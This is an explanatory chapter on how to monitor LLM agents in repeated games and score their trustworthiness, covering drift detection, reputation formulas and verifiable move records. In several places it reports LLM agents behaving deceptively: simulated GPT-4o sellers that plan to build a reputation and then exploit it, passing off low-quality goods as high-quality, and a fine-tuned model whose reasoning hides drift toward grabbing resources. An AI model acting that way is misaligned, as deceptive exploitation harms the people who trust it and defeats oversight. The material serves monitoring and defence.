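Memory limits can make an agent change its behaviour at a predictable moment. A Grim Trigger player that sees only the last ten rounds will punish a single defection for ten rounds and then start cooperating again, because the defection has dropped out of its prompt.

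### New versions behind an old name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine providers they examined publish a list of which dated version each such name currently refers to.

A dated name is better evidence but may not be conclusive. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. Its main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was zero in every June run. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference. The paper attributes it to an unannounced update, but this is an inference, because the researchers could not see what OpenAI was running.

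Some changes are temporary. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations judge government policies twice a day for 30 days. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral judgments. It returned to normal on the release day, and neither its published system prompt nor its answers about itself had changed. Mistral's chatbot changed permanently on the day its interface changed, and its stated confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale. Neither case involved a game, but a match played on one of those days could have been affected in the same way, and readers couldn't detect this from a record that gives only the month.

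An analyst can test whether the model has changed by saving prompts from the earlier period, including the histories in them, and sending them to the model again later. The partner's moves and the visible history are then identical, so a difference in the answers could come from a change in the model, its settings or the provider's surrounding software, but not from the partner or the history. The analyst needs many answers to each prompt from both periods, because a single answer may differ by chance.

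Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how large those chance differences can be. He asked 40 model configurations the same questions twice, about whether they would take more resources or power than a task required. Two samples from an unchanged configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test would catch 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. If an agent defects unprovoked 5 per cent of the time and the record has 100 opportunities in each of two periods, the standard error of the difference is

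√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.031

The smallest detectable drift is therefore about 9 percentage points. Detecting a drift half that size would take 400 opportunities in each period. An analyst who finds no change should also report this limit, because the defection rate could have doubled without being detected.

Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide drift. He trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful, and another only on correct advice. When the first copy reasoned before answering, it behaved about as well as the second on the self-interest questions (a difference of 1.2 points, within the noise). With reasoning switched off, it did 30.4 points worse. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money might therefore see a sudden change in an agent whose model has stayed the same for months.

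### Detecting a change with a cumulative sum

An analyst who watches an agent over time wants to notice a change quickly without constant false alarms. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised. Suppose the normal rate of unprovoked defection is 5 per cent and the analyst wants to detect a rise to 50 per cent. Each time the agent has an opportunity for an unprovoked defection, its move changes a running total by the logarithm of how much likelier the move is at the higher rate:

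Defection: ln(0.50/0.05) = ln(10) ≈ +2.30

Cooperation: ln(0.50/0.95) ≈ −0.64

The analyst resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Otherwise, a long peaceful record would build up a large negative total, and a newly hostile agent could defect many times before anyone noticed. The analyst raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, such as 4. Two defections in a row bring the total to 4.61, which triggers the alarm, but with one cooperation between them it reaches only 3.96.

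These are B's totals over the first 12 rounds. They exclude round 5 because A had just defected, so a defection by B would have been provoked.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's move | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 2.68 | 2.04 | 1.40 | 3.70 | 6.00 |

The alarm for B comes in round 12, while A's total never exceeds 2.30. The alarm means that B's recent moves fit a defection rate of 50 per cent much better than one of 5 per cent. It does not show that B changed, because B made its first unprovoked defection in round 3 and may have been defecting about a quarter of the time from the start. To conclude that B changed, the analyst would also need an earlier stretch of play in which B's rate was about 5 per cent.

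A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the moves are independent, the averages are:

| Threshold | Opportunities between false alarms, at 5% | Opportunities until detection after a rise to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 340 | About 5 |
| 6 | About 2,150 | About 7 |

Waiting for two more moves cuts false alarms to a sixth, which is worth the delay unless each defection is very harmful. Someone who monitors 1,000 well-behaved agents with a threshold of 4 should expect about three false alarms every round.

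*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that there are lower limits on how long any method takes to detect a change, and that the cumulative sum comes close to them when false alarms are rare. This assumes that the analyst has the right probabilities. In the paper's test on detecting made-up statements in a language model's output, which used a badly fitting probability model, the delay was 41 tokens (word fragments), far above the lower limit.

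Settings that work for one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes detection rules developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another rule caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. An analyst should therefore measure each agent's normal rate before choosing the weights and the threshold.

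The weights also determine which changes the method can detect. With the weights above, the total rises on average only if the agent defects in more than about 22 per cent of its opportunities. If the rate rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the total would usually drift back to zero, and the alarm would sound only if several defections happened to fall close together. Weights suited to that smaller rise would add ln(3) = 1.10 for each defection and subtract 0.11 for each cooperation, but detection would take much longer.

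A simpler method is to count defections in a moving window, such as the last ten opportunities. At the normal rate of 5 per cent, a given window has three or more defections only about 1 per cent of the time. Large changes show up quickly in a short window, but small ones are easy to miss. A long window can reveal small changes, though it mixes new moves with many old ones. The analyst has to choose the window in advance, because searching a long record for its worst ten rounds will turn up a cluster of defections in almost any agent's play. Vasilyev had picked out the five unusual days by looking at the data, so for his significance test he instead compared all days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 with all days after it. Most of the differences remained significant, even though the first group now included four ordinary days.

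### Differences between generations and providers

Two studies from spring 2026 compared models from several generations and providers. All of these models now have successors. In the April study, Affonso ran 16 mostly smaller models against one another, themselves and fixed strategies, five times for each combination. Nine larger models faced only the fixed strategies. The two groups had different partners, so their rates are not comparable and the table lists them separately. The figures are percentages from ten cooperation games.

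| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smaller models, all partners* | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| *Larger models, fixed strategies only* | | | |
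| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |

The partners' behaviour doesn't explain these large differences. GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated even when its partner had just cooperated, while GPT-4o Mini usually did. A firm that replaced one model with the other could no longer rely on the old record.

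Affonso's summary of the trends, a 33-fold fall in OpenAI's cooperation and a steady rise in Google's, is less convincing. The 33-fold figure comes from comparing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Between the two Mini models, the fall is eightfold. He also writes that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini, but their defection rates are 93.7 and 49.7 per cent, a less than twofold difference. Among the larger models, OpenAI's cooperation fell and then recovered, and Google's dropped by 20 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The next version's cooperation rate would be hard to predict from these figures.

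In the May study, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies for the prisoner's dilemma instead of playing it. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts and turned them into programs. He then simulated populations of 12 players in which successful attitudes spread until one had taken over, with 500 runs per condition. With the plainest prompt and equal starting numbers of each attitude, aggression took over in 2 per cent of the runs that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies. An earlier study had found 4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

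Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that Claude's basic disposition is stable across generations, but his results under other conditions don't support this. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12 per cent of runs with the newer model's strategies and 36 per cent with the older one's. When each move also had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggression took over in 60 per cent of runs with the newer model's strategies and 41 per cent with the older one's.

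He also calls the provider the strongest correlate of the outcome. But with equal starting numbers and the plain prompt, aggression took over in 14 per cent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 per cent for each of the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also from Google. One of his largest gaps between providers, 65 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash against 12 per cent for Claude, compares the two models under different prompts. With the plain prompt for both, the figures are 24 and 12 per cent. The experiment measures how well a model's strategies do when someone asks for a given attitude, which may have little to do with how the model itself would play.

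### What a clean record predicts

Suppose an agent has played 100 rounds without defecting. If its true defection rate were p, and the rounds were independent, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The 95 per cent upper bound on the agent's defection rate is therefore about 3 per cent per round. For longer records, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of rounds, so 300 clean rounds give a bound of 1 per cent. A 3 per cent bound still allows a 95 per cent chance that the agent will defect at least once in the next 100 rounds.

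The calculation also requires past and future rounds to be comparable, with the same model version and settings, and similar games, partners and stakes. If the 100 rounds come from five matches in which no agent defected, they may be closer to five independent observations than to 100.

Stakes are the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose that the repair firm's sales agent has delivered 100 parts at 20 dollars each, and a household now wants to order a boiler for 2,000 dollars. The household thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is honest about small orders but will keep the money from a large one. Both kinds of agent would have delivered all 100 parts, so the record is equally likely under either explanation:

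(0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

The household's suspicion should stay at 10 per cent, even after a million more small deliveries. The record is much stronger evidence against a careless agent that fails to deliver 5 per cent of orders of any size. Such an agent has only a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100 deliveries without a failure, so a 10 per cent suspicion that the agent is careless would fall below 0.1 per cent.

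A few large orders would help far more. If a dishonest agent would steal half of the time when the stakes are high, one honest large delivery lowers the probability that the suspected agent is dishonest from 10 to 5.3 per cent, and five lower it to 0.3 per cent. This evidence covers only stakes up to the largest one tested, and the calculation assumes that the agent didn't recognise the orders as a test.

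### Building a good record in order to exploit it

An agent might behave well on small orders so that someone will trust it with a large one. This costs it little if every honest sale makes a profit. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) says that agents that build credibility and then gradually defect have been little studied. The pattern is well known in human behaviour. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left the site.

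*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such plans in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, over ten rounds. Sellers earned 4 dollars for honestly selling a high-quality product and 6 for passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller. The researchers asked the sellers about their intentions before they acted. Every seller planned to cheat when the market was about to close, and 23.2 per cent planned to build a reputation on small sales and exploit it on larger ones.

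The sellers' actions were milder than their plans. About 13 per cent of sales were fraudulent when ratings were the only safeguard. Sales of low-quality goods peaked in the first round and then levelled off, with no surge at the end, although these counts include goods that sellers honestly described as low-quality. The questions put to the sellers may have prompted their plans, and they had no reason to build a reputation, because buyers bought everything on offer regardless of ratings. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated from the first round, earning up to 54 dollars a round instead of 16.

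Three precautions can make this kind of exploitation less attractive: varying the stakes, keeping the end uncertain and limiting how much anyone can lose at once. Game theory gives a rough idea of how they interact. Take a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma whose partner follows Grim Trigger. In the current round, all payoffs are multiplied by s, and later rounds return to normal. Defecting now gains (T − R)s points, but costs R − P points in every later round. Cooperation is still worthwhile if

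s ≤ δ(R − P)/((1 − δ)(T − R))

With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9 times the normal stakes, so this player would cooperate at 8 times and defect at 10. At δ = 0.5 the limit equals the normal stakes. In a known last round it is zero, so the player would defect at any stakes.

A cap on the stakes therefore helps only if the agent expects more business. The household could pay for the boiler in instalments as the work progresses, which reduces how much the sales agent can take at once. Unpredictable stakes are safer than steadily rising ones, which give an exploiter a reason to wait for the biggest order. Giving recent rounds more weight in a score would not help, because an exploiter also cooperates in the rounds just before it defects.

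Keeping the end uncertain may encourage cooperation less among language models than the theory predicts. In *CoopEval* (2026), showing players how their partners had treated others promoted cooperation more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what one would expect. An agent may also know that its owner is about to shut it down, even if nobody else does.

A deposit reduces the need to predict what an agent will do. In a second version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers put down 8 dollars to guarantee a high-quality product. A buyer who received a low-quality one could pay 1 dollar to challenge the sale and claim the deposit. If buyers challenge a fraction p of these frauds, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the 4 dollars earned by selling honestly once p exceeds one quarter. Fraud fell to about 3 per cent of sales. In a further test,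 sellers received messages about a price war, and the average number of fraudulent sales was 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

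## How is the record turned into a trust score?

A trust score is a number calculated from a record to predict how an agent will treat a partner. The cooperation rate has two problems as a trust score. It gives 100 per cent both to an agent that has cooperated in its only round and to one that has cooperated in all 100 of its rounds, and it gives no score to an agent with no record. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a formula for online marketplaces that solves both problems.

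### The beta model

The scorer counts an agent's good acts (r) and bad acts (s), which in the prisoner's dilemma are usually its cooperations and defections. With a uniform prior, as in the ranges for A's and B's forgiveness, the true probability of a good act then follows a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution. The score is the average of the distribution:

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The formula works as if every agent began with one good act and one bad one. A newcomer scores 0.5, an agent with a single good act scores 0.67, and an agent with 100 good acts and no bad ones scores 0.99. In the 20-round match, A and B each cooperated 15 times and defected 5 times, so both score

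(15 + 1)/(15 + 5 + 2) = 16/22 ≈ 0.73

The middle 95 per cent of the distribution runs from 0.53 to 0.89, which the score alone doesn't show. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a later model for software agents, therefore adds a measure of confidence, which is the probability that the agent's true rate lies within a chosen margin of its score. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is 0.39 for an agent with 3 good acts out of 4, 0.71 for A or B, and more than 0.99 for an agent with 150 good acts out of 200.

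Some acts also matter more than others. Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split a single act into a good part and a bad part, and give more weight to expensive transactions. Suppose the repair firm's sales agent makes its 100 deliveries at 20 dollars each, then keeps the 2,000 dollars for the boiler. If all transactions count equally, its score is 101/103, or 0.98. If they count in proportion to their price, the boiler counts as much as the 100 deliveries together, and the score drops to 0.5. Later customers can use the lower score as a warning, but it comes too late to help the household that paid for the boiler.

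### Forgetting old rounds

An agent's behavior may change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. The latest act has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. Over a long record, the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.9, this sum is 10, so the score has an effective memory of about ten rounds.

One example is an agent that receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score falls to 0.5 only after the last bad rating. With λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven bad ratings.

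This speed also limits how reliable an agent can look. With a total weight of 10, even a perfect record scores at most 11/12, or 0.92, so a fixed pass mark may be unreachable. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for language-model agents in which an agent's beta score must exceed a threshold, such as 0.98, before the agent gets access to more sensitive information. If all acts count equally and the agent starts at 0.5, it needs 49 good acts in a row to pass 0.98. With one bad act on its record, it needs 98 good ones. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it could never pass; the factor would have to be about 0.98 or higher.

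### Should retaliation count against an agent?

So far the score treats A's retaliation and B's unprovoked defections as equally bad. If the scorer leaves out provoked defections, A has one bad act and B has four:

A: (15 + 1)/(15 + 1 + 2) = 16/18 ≈ 0.89

B: (15 + 1)/(15 + 4 + 2) = 16/21 ≈ 0.76

Adding a forgetting factor of 0.9 changes the comparison again:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every defection | 0.73 | 0.73 |
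| Count every defection, with forgetting | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Leave out provoked defections | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Leave out provoked defections, with forgetting | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The same 40 moves can therefore put A ahead of B, level with B or behind B. B is ahead in the second row because A defected twice in the last four rounds and B only once. The gap is widest in the third row, but the two distributions behind those scores still give a 13 per cent chance that B's true rate is higher.

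The exemption is also lopsided because, after a partner defects, cooperating earns an agent a good mark but defecting doesn't lower its score. B earned four of its 15 good marks this way, and A earned only one. If the scorer leaves out every round that followed a partner's defection, whether the agent cooperated or defected, A scores 15/17 (0.88) and B scores 12/17 (0.71).

The choice between these methods is an old problem in the theory of indirect reciprocity, which explains how cooperation can survive among players who seldom meet twice. Players help partners who have helped others, so they benefit from having a good reputation. It is hard to decide what should damage that reputation. Under a first-order rule, reputation depends only on the act, so any defection counts against a player, even a refusal to help a known cheat. Players who want a good reputation therefore have to keep cooperating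 with cheats.

Under a higher-order rule, the score also depends on whom the act was done to. *CoopEval* describes one such rule, called Standing, under which every player starts with a good label and loses it only by defecting against a partner whose label is good. Theorists like such rules because a player can punish a bad partner without losing its own good label, although *CoopEval* cites an experiment in which people seemed to judge mostly by the act alone. Higher-order rules also need far more information. To judge A's defection against B, the scorer needs B's record, and to judge that record it needs the records of B's earlier partners.

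In the 20-round match, B loses its good label under Standing by defecting in round 3. In the strict version that *CoopEval* uses for a proof, a player can never regain the label, so A could defect against B for the rest of the match and still be labelled good. A therefore keeps its good label despite its unprovoked defection in round 17. Under a milder version that let B earn the label back by cooperating, that defection would count against A.

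An aggressor can also abuse the simpler exemption for provoked defections. Suppose an agent defects in round 1 and then copies its partner's last move, while its partner plays Tit-for-Tat. The two take turns defecting for the whole match. In 20 rounds the aggressor defects ten times, but only the first defection counts, because the other nine each follow one by its partner. The aggressor scores 11/13, or 0.85, which is better than B's score, and the victim scores only slightly more, at 0.92. After 200 rounds the aggressor's score would be 0.98.

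One remedy is to exempt a defection only if the agent did not start the conflict. A conflict lasts from the first defection until both players cooperate again. Under this rule, the aggressor's score falls to 0.5 and the victim's stays at 0.92. A's score drops from 0.89 to 0.84, because its defection in round 19 belongs to the conflict it began in round 17. But the rule is harsh on accidents, because a single defection caused by an execution error makes the agent responsible for every defection it makes in the conflict that follows.

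Rules that depend on the victim's label also let an aggressor exploit the victim without losing reputation if the aggressor can ruin that label first, for example with fabricated ratings.

### Reports from other agents

An agent that has never met B can ask others about it. In Teacy and colleagues' model, an agent relies on its own experience if it has enough confidence in that experience, and otherwise asks for reports. It can then add the reported counts to its own. If it has seen 3 good acts and 1 bad one, one witness reports 15 good and 5 bad, and another reports 9 and 1, the totals are 27 good and 7 bad. Adding 1 to each total gives a score of 28/36, or 0.78. Witnesses with more experience have more influence because they report larger counts.

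Adding the counts is correct only if B treats everyone alike and the witnesses tell the truth. But B may take more care with a valuable customer, a friend of B's may exaggerate how well B behaves, and a competitor may understate it. Witnesses also need to classify acts in the same way. B could honestly report five bad acts by A, or only one if it leaves out provoked defections. A report that lists the moves in order avoids this problem, because the receiver can classify them by its own rule.

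Human ratings show how strategic reports can be. According to *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, an earlier study of eBay found that ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that people rated partners partly to return a favour or take revenge.

Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of a report according to the reputation of the witness. Suppose the witness has a record of R good acts and S bad ones, and reports r good acts and s bad ones by the target. The report then counts as only

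r′ = 2Rr/((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

good acts. The number of bad acts, s′, comes from the same formula with s in place of the r in the numerator. For a report of 15 good acts and 5 bad ones, the results are:

| Witness's own record | Good acts counted | Bad acts counted | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 good, 0 bad | 14.7 | 4.9 | 0.73 |
| 8 good, 0 bad | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.68 |
| 8 good, 8 bad | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
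| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A report from a witness with a bad record moves the score towards 0.5, the value for a stranger, rather than towards the opposite of what the witness reported. This is sensible because the witness may still be telling the truth.

A weakness of the method is that an agent could deliver every order and still lie when reporting on its competitors. Teacy and colleagues instead judge a witness by how accurate its past reports proved to be. They contrast this with methods that distrust any witness who disagrees with the majority, which usually assume that liars are a minority. Neither approach prevents the same evidence from being counted twice when one witness repeats what another told it.

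### Five mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) tests whether reports from others help an agent in a repeated game by comparing five ways of estimating trust. The players were programs that learn from rewards, not language models. Each one played 47 fixed strategies in matches of 25 rounds, repeated five times. The table gives the average points per match and the average against "probing" opponents, which defect to test whether the other player will tolerate it.

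| Mechanism | Evidence it uses | All opponents | Probing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVOS-like | Own experience and discounted reports | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Hearsay | Reports only | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Personal | Own experience, with recent rounds counting more | 61.4 | 33.2 |
| Bayesian | The probability that the opponent is a cooperator, a reciprocator or a defector | 53.6 | 34.8 |
| Adversarial | Distorted reports | 45.2 | 46.8 |

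The first three mechanisms did significantly better than the last. The differences among the first four could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that reports improve the overall result. The most suggestive difference was against probing opponents, where agents with reports scored 17 points more than agents that relied on their own experience. A warning is most useful against such opponents, because an agent without one has to be exploited before it learns anything.

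One reason for caution is that the TRAVOS-like and Hearsay agents got identical results against every class of opponent, so the experiment can't show what direct experience adds to reports. Another is that Babashov and Gini first define the Adversarial mechanism as sending false reports, but later discuss it as a defensive way of playing. They also did not test the trust mechanisms separately from the planning and network components they added to their agents.

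The payoffs are a bigger problem because they don't form a prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point if both defect, but a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, so cooperating is the better reply to a defector. An agent that trusts too easily loses less here than it would in a real prisoner's dilemma.

An agent can earn many points by cooperating steadily or by winning a partner's confidence and then exploiting it, and its total does not show which it did. Babashov and Gini themselves point out this problem, which they call the scoring paradox. Points measure how well an agent uses its trust in others, not how far others should trust it.

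### Do language-model agents use records well?

A language-model agent often has no formula for trust and has only its partner's record in the prompt. *CoopEval* tested six configurations of models that all have successors: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt instructed each to maximise its own points.

The agents played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a shared pool. In a trust game, an investor and a trustee chose at the same time, so the trustee did not know how much it had received when deciding whether to share. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the seller who named the lower price earned that price plus 2 and the other earned the lower price minus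 2, so each had a reason to undercut the other.

The researchers then added different mechanisms to these games. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | A single round with no history | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same partners again, with the last three rounds visible | 0.59 |
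| First-order reputation | New partners each round, with their recent rounds visible | 0.32 |
| Higher-order reputation | The same, plus the recent rounds of their past partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | A program that moves for every player who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Binding payments that depend on each player's move | 0.80 |

With repetition and reputation, the researchers told the models there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. They always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight to match those odds. With mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on them. A good mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects otherwise, so nobody who delegates can be exploited. The models did best with contracts and mediators, which mostly replace trust with a guarantee.

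The researchers prove that cooperation can be stable under all of these mechanisms if another round is likely enough, and that their settings met this condition. A lack of incentive therefore does not explain the poor results with reputation. But constant defection by everyone is also stable, so the models still had to find the better outcome.

The weakness of reputation appears in all four games:

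| Game | Repetition | First-order reputation | Higher-order reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Public goods | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The researchers conclude that higher-order information did more harm than good. The trust game results support this conclusion, but the prisoner's dilemma results are less clear, since higher-order reputation gave the better result in two of the five combinations of history length and continuation probability tested. The extra information was also presented as a long nested list of who had done what to whom, so the models may have had trouble with the format rather than with judging an act by who its victim was.

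The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, the opposite of what they would have done if they had been rewarding good conduct. They treated partners that had just defected worst, defecting against them 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

This comparison is flawed because partners lack a history only in the first round. By the time a model met a partner with a good record, other partners might already have exploited it and made it wary of everyone. Introducing newcomers in the middle of a match could help separate this wariness from neglect of reputation. The models' written reasoning does fit neglect. Another model, which sorted their reasons into categories, found uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of decisions with reputation, but no mention of reciprocity.

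The results also depend on the mix of players. The researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more gained a larger share. The average payoff rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, so it is unknown whether its results would also have improved.

### From observation to belief to action

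An agent may fail to use a record because it misjudges its partner or because it judges correctly and then acts badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, for both problems. Each model played repeated games against an opponent that chose between two moves with fixed probabilities, which the model had to work out from the history. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical program, to read the model's estimate from its internal activity, and they also asked the model for its estimate directly.

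The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones, so asking a model how far it trusts its partner may give a worse answer than reading its internal activity. But the internal estimates also had flaws. After many rounds, the probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activity more easily than those in the middle. The models also reacted less to new evidence as the matches went on. By round 10, the agreement between their internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial level.

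The models' larger problem was using the estimate to choose a move. In about 95 per cent of games, the best reply to the model's internal estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama closed only about a third of the gap between random play and the best possible play. When Sobotka and colleagues put the internal estimates into the prompt, the models' moves changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently rise.

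That last result is discouraging for anyone hoping to help a language-model agent by adding a trust score to its prompt. However, it comes from small and medium-sized open models playing opponents that never reacted to what the model did. The games also had random payoffs, so they tested whether a model could exploit a prediction rather than whether it could build a relationship. Still, it would be safer to have ordinary software calculate the score and apply a fixed rule, such as refusing to pay in advance when the score is too low, than to leave both steps to the model.

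### One number or several?

A fixed decision rule requires a numerical score. Suppose a household can pay 20 dollars in advance for a part that is worth 25 dollars to it. It gains 5 dollars if the seller delivers and loses 20 if the seller doesn't, so paying makes sense if the probability of delivery is above 20/25, or 0.8. Suppose also that A and B are sellers. If the scorer leaves out provoked defections, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.76, so the household would deal only with A. If the scorer counts every defection, the household would deal with neither.

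A single number also makes it easy to compare many agents. If everyone agrees on the formula in advance, nobody can choose the measure that makes a favoured agent look best. A short summary may also suit language models, which did not clearly benefit from longer histories in *CoopEval*.

No single number can rank A and B for every partner. A mostly copies its partner's last move, while B hardly reacts to it. A partner that always cooperates should therefore choose A, and one that often defects should choose B. A pooled score would hide this reversal. If the partner's moves are random, A and B are equally cooperative when the partner cooperates about 74 per cent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on only five defections by each partner.

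Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing an agent separately for different obligations, since it may provide one service well and another badly. A profile would therefore list how often the agent defects unprovoked, retaliates, and forgives a partner that resumes cooperating, with the number of opportunities for each. It would also list the tasks, the largest stakes and the model version that the rates are based on.

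Anyone who needs a single score can calculate one from the profile for the decision they face. For example, the seller would treat a late payment as a defection. A household whose agent pays late one time in ten could therefore expect A to cooperate about 86 per cent of the time and B about 72 per cent. If the agent paid late half the time, the figures would be 56 per cent for A and 76 per cent for B.

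## How can an outsider verify the record?

The household that prefers A to B has never watched either of them play. It relies on a record from the agents, their owners or a registry, and any of these may gain from falsifying it. Before relying on a score, an outsider should check five things:

- The recorded moves are the ones the agents played.
- Each agent chose its move before it saw its partner's.
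- No match is missing.
- The named agent, running the named model version, made the moves.
- The score follows from the moves.

### Committing to a move before revealing it

Two agents that exchange messages over a network can't move at exactly the same time. If A sends its move first, B can read it before choosing. To prevent this, each agent can first send a hash of its move. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. With a good hash function, it is impractical to recover the text from the hash or to find a second text with the same hash.

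The agents also need digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In round 3 of the example match, A cooperated and B defected. With hashes and signatures, the round would go like this:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a move and a long secret random number | C and *a* | D and *b* |
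| 2. Hash the match, round, player, move and number | Hash of "match 1, round 3, A, C, *a*" | Hash of "match 1, round 3, B, D, *b*" |
| 3. Sign the hash and send it | Sends its hash | Sends its hash |
| 4. When both hashes have arrived, reveal the move and number | Reveals C and *a* | Reveals D and *b* |
| 5. Recalculate the partner's hash and compare | Checks B's hash | Checks A's hash |
| 6. Sign the finished record | Signs first | Signs the record together with A's signature |

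After step 3, B can no longer switch to C, because it would need a number that, combined with C, produces the hash it has already sent.

The random number keeps the move secret. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of the letter C alone always begins with 6b23c0d5 and the hash of D with 3f39d5c3, so A could identify B's move by hashing both letters and comparing the results. The player's name prevents copying. Without it, B could wait for A's hash, send back an identical one, and then repeat A's move and number once A had revealed them. B would match A's move in every round and appear to reciprocate perfectly.

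An agent can still refuse to reveal its move. Suppose B commits to C and then sees that A defected. To avoid scoring 0, B might claim that it lost its connection. The players therefore need a deadline and a rule for missing reveals, such as counting them as defections. Counting them as defections also punishes an agent whose connection really failed, though.

Each round's record can include the hash of the record before it to reveal later changes. If someone changes B's move in round 3 from D to C, the hash of that record no longer matches the one stored in round 4. To hide the change, the forger would have to rewrite every later round and get both players to sign again. The two players could agree to do this, so they should publish the final hash somewhere they can't edit it, such as on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers.

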